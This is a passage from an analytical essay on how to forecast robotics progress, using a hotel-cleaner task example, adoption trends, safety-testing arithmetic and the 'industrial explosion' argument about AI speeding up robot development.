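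Investment pays for more attempts, but it doesn't show that any of them will work. Other well-funded machines have missed their predicted dates. Brooks recalls a 2022 forecast that electric air taxis would earn $1.5 billion worldwide in 2025. They earned nothing that year, and two of the best-known companies, Volocopter and Lilium, became insolvent.

### Which tasks become contests

We can't infer how much physical work robots can do from the number of their victories over human champions, or from how fast that number grows. A company usually challenges champions when it thinks its robot can win, and the public rarely hears about the tasks at which it would lose. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of physical task and robots beat the best humans at ten of them. If companies hold public contests in only those ten, robots win every contest while leading at 1 per cent of tasks. If robots later lead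 at 20 and companies hold contests in all of them, the number of victories doubles, but robots still lead at only 2 per cent of tasks.

Developers also choose the setting. Brooks says that the "homes" in humanoid videos are film sets with wide, clear walkways and nobody else around. He suggests comparing robots with children. A four-year-old can walk through an unfamiliar house, climb its stairs, open a door with a strange handle and close it again. No company advertises such a comparison, though it would test broad ability better than a sprint does.

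Task lists drawn up without regard to what robots could already do give a better measure of progress. DARPA based its 2015 tasks on the needs of a disaster site, and many robots fell over. The BEHAVIOR Challenge draws on a survey of what people want robots to do for them, and its leading score more than doubled in a year, though only in simulation. The three AI Impacts milestones date from 2016, and robots have clearly reached one. Robots have made real progress on these lists too, but they perform at a much lower level than in races.

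### A job of ten tasks

Even an accurate list of the tasks robots can do can mislead readers about how many jobs robots can take over. Suppose a hotel cleaner's job has ten tasks and takes 30 minutes a room. A robot does eight of them, including vacuuming, mopping and wiping surfaces, ten times as fast as a person and with fewer mistakes. It can't do the other two, changing the bedding and tidying around guests' belongings, which take a person 12 of the 30 minutes.

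| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Tasks at which the robot beats a person | 8 of 10 |
| Share of the cleaner's time spent on those tasks | 60% |
| Rooms the robot can finish alone | None |
| Time per room if robot and cleaner take turns | 13.8 minutes, down from 30 |
| Cleaners needed if they do only the other two tasks | 40% of the original number |

The hotel has automated eight tasks and still needs cleaners, but it can employ fewer of them. The number depends on whether it can separate the cleaners' tasks from the robots'. If cleaners can move from room to room while robots work elsewhere, 40 can do the work of 100. If the two remaining tasks come up unpredictably and someone has to stay nearby, the saving could be much smaller.

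If the robot did its eight tasks a hundred times as fast as a person instead of ten times, each room would take only 1.6 minutes less. Teaching it to change the bedding, even at a person's pace, would save the cleaner about six minutes, assuming the two remaining tasks take equally long. A better sprint time is the first kind of improvement, since it makes a robot faster at something it already does well.

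The same problem applies across an economy. If robots could do 90 per cent of all tasks, and the tasks they couldn't do were spread at random, they could do every task in only 35 per cent of ten-task jobs (0.9¹⁰). The true figure could be well above 35 per cent, because the tasks robots can't do cluster in certain jobs. A robot with poor hands, for example, will fail at many tasks in some jobs and none in others.

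People can also change the job to suit the machine. A dishwasher sprays dishes instead of scrubbing them with a sponge, and a hotel could choose bedding that is easier for a robot to handle. Instead of waiting for a robot that can wire a house on site, builders could install much of the wiring in wall panels at a factory, where a fixed robot arm might do the work. Industrial robots succeeded this way, and the same approach could let narrow machines do many more jobs. It works less well in existing homes, because few people want to rebuild their rooms around a robot.

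### When one measure stops improving

Fast progress on one measure can stop for reasons that have little to do with engineering. Battery-electric cars rose from 5.3 per cent of US car sales in early 2022 to 8.1 per cent at the end of 2023, according to figures Brooks collected. At that rate they would have reached nearly 12 per cent by the second quarter of 2025, but the actual figure was 7.4 per cent. Electric cars made up 89 per cent of sales in Norway in 2024, largely because of taxes on petrol cars, so the technology had not reached a limit. Buyers and governments decide how fast such machines spread, and they may be just as slow to accept humanoids.

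A test can also become too easy. The RoboEval contest can hardly measure further progress because its leading models almost never fail, but robots may still be improving. Organisers can set harder tasks, and engineers can apply the same methods to other problems, as they did when they took reinforcement learning in simulation from drones to table tennis.

People who predict that a trend will end have often been wrong, too. Moravec recalls that engineers in the mid-1970s expected chips to stop shrinking once their smallest details reached about 3 micrometres. In 1996 newspapers and scientific magazines printed similar warnings about 0.1 micrometres. The industry got past both limits because enough money was at stake to bring solutions out of research laboratories, where some had existed for years. Robotics could follow this pattern if sales keep growing. But chipmakers had the clear target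 of fitting more components on each chip, while roboticists don't agree on what would give a machine dexterous hands.

### Could AI speed up robotics?

The strongest reason to expect faster progress than in the past comes from outside robotics. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, make the case in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They start from AI that can do all the thinking in research, engineering and management, and describe three stages:

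1. AI directs human workers, who supply the hands. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that physical output could grow about tenfold within a few years.
2. Robots replace those workers and build more robots and factories, so that the whole system doubles in size about once a year.
3. Very small machines copy themselves within days or weeks.

Yearly doubling would multiply the number of robots by about 1,000 in ten years. In the first stage, people do whatever the robots can't, so robots can help build more robots before they have good hands.

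This argument depends on how soon AI can do the thinking and how much of the remaining delay is physical, not on race results or the historical trend in robotics. Forecasts that leave out physical work are therefore still relevant to robots, as estimates of when the first stage could begin.

Robotics research resembles the hotel room, since faster thinking speeds up only part of it:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (physical share + thinking share ÷ s)

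Suppose developing a new robot takes ten years, half spent on design, programming and analysis and half on building and testing. If AI does the design, programming and analysis ten times as fast, the project takes 5.5 years. Even with a millionfold speedup, it would take about five years, because building and testing would take as long as before.

Davidson and Hadshar reply, reasonably, that the physical half can shrink as well. AI can choose better experiments, replace some of them with simulations and run many at once. For example, to be 95 per cent confident that a robot seriously injures someone less than once in a million hours, its makers need about 3 million hours of testing without such an injury. A hundred robots working eight hours a day would take ten years to reach that total, while a thousand working around the clock would take four months. But a major software change could make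 the earlier hours poor evidence, and the makers would have to start again.

Some safety problems also need an invention before testing can begin. Industrial robots have a red button that cuts power to the motors, but a walking humanoid without power may fall on someone. Brooks's earlier company, Rethink Robotics, solved a similar problem for robot arms. When somebody cut the power, the falling arm turned its motors, and a circuit used the current they generated to brake the arm. Nobody has an equally simple solution for a robot that has to balance. A humanoid twice as tall as another, with the same proportions, weighs eight times as much and hits the ground with 16 times the energy. Smaller robots are therefore less dangerous, but they can't help an elderly person out of bed.

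Brooks argues in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that people mistake the speed of hype for the speed of everything else. By his estimates, a new idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Software then takes another 20 years or more to spread, and hardware takes longer. In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, he describes an idea of his own from about 1985 that now helps drones and farm robots but took thirty years to start becoming practical. If we count from Google's RT-1 in 2022, his estimates would put a solid demonstration of broad ability between 2032 and 2042, and widespread use no earlier than the 2050s.

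When a reader suggested that these periods are getting shorter, Brooks replied that people always believe their own time is different. History supports him, but his examples come from a time when people did all the research, and Davidson and Hadshar expect that to change. Astral Codex Ten also notes that AI has so far spread faster than personal computers did in nearly every way, though this is evidence about software, which, unlike robots, doesn't need factories.

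Factories are probably a smaller obstacle than Brooks suggests, at least over two decades. The total number of launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket grew by 38 per cent a year for eight years, which surprised Brooks, who calls this a very high rate for complex technology. If humanoid shipments, now about 50,000 a year, grew at that rate, they would reach about 31 million in 2046, a third of the number of motor vehicles the world now makes each year. If they doubled every year, they would pass 50 million in 2036.

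Shorter deadlines are much less plausible. Brooks cites a chief executive who expects humanoids in 10 per cent of US households by 2030, which would take about 13 million robots. Even if shipments doubled every year and every robot went to an American home, companies would have shipped only about 1.6 million by the end of 2030. To reach 13 million, shipments would have to almost quadruple each year. They grew faster than that in the year to mid-2026, but from a very small base, and few of the buyers were households.
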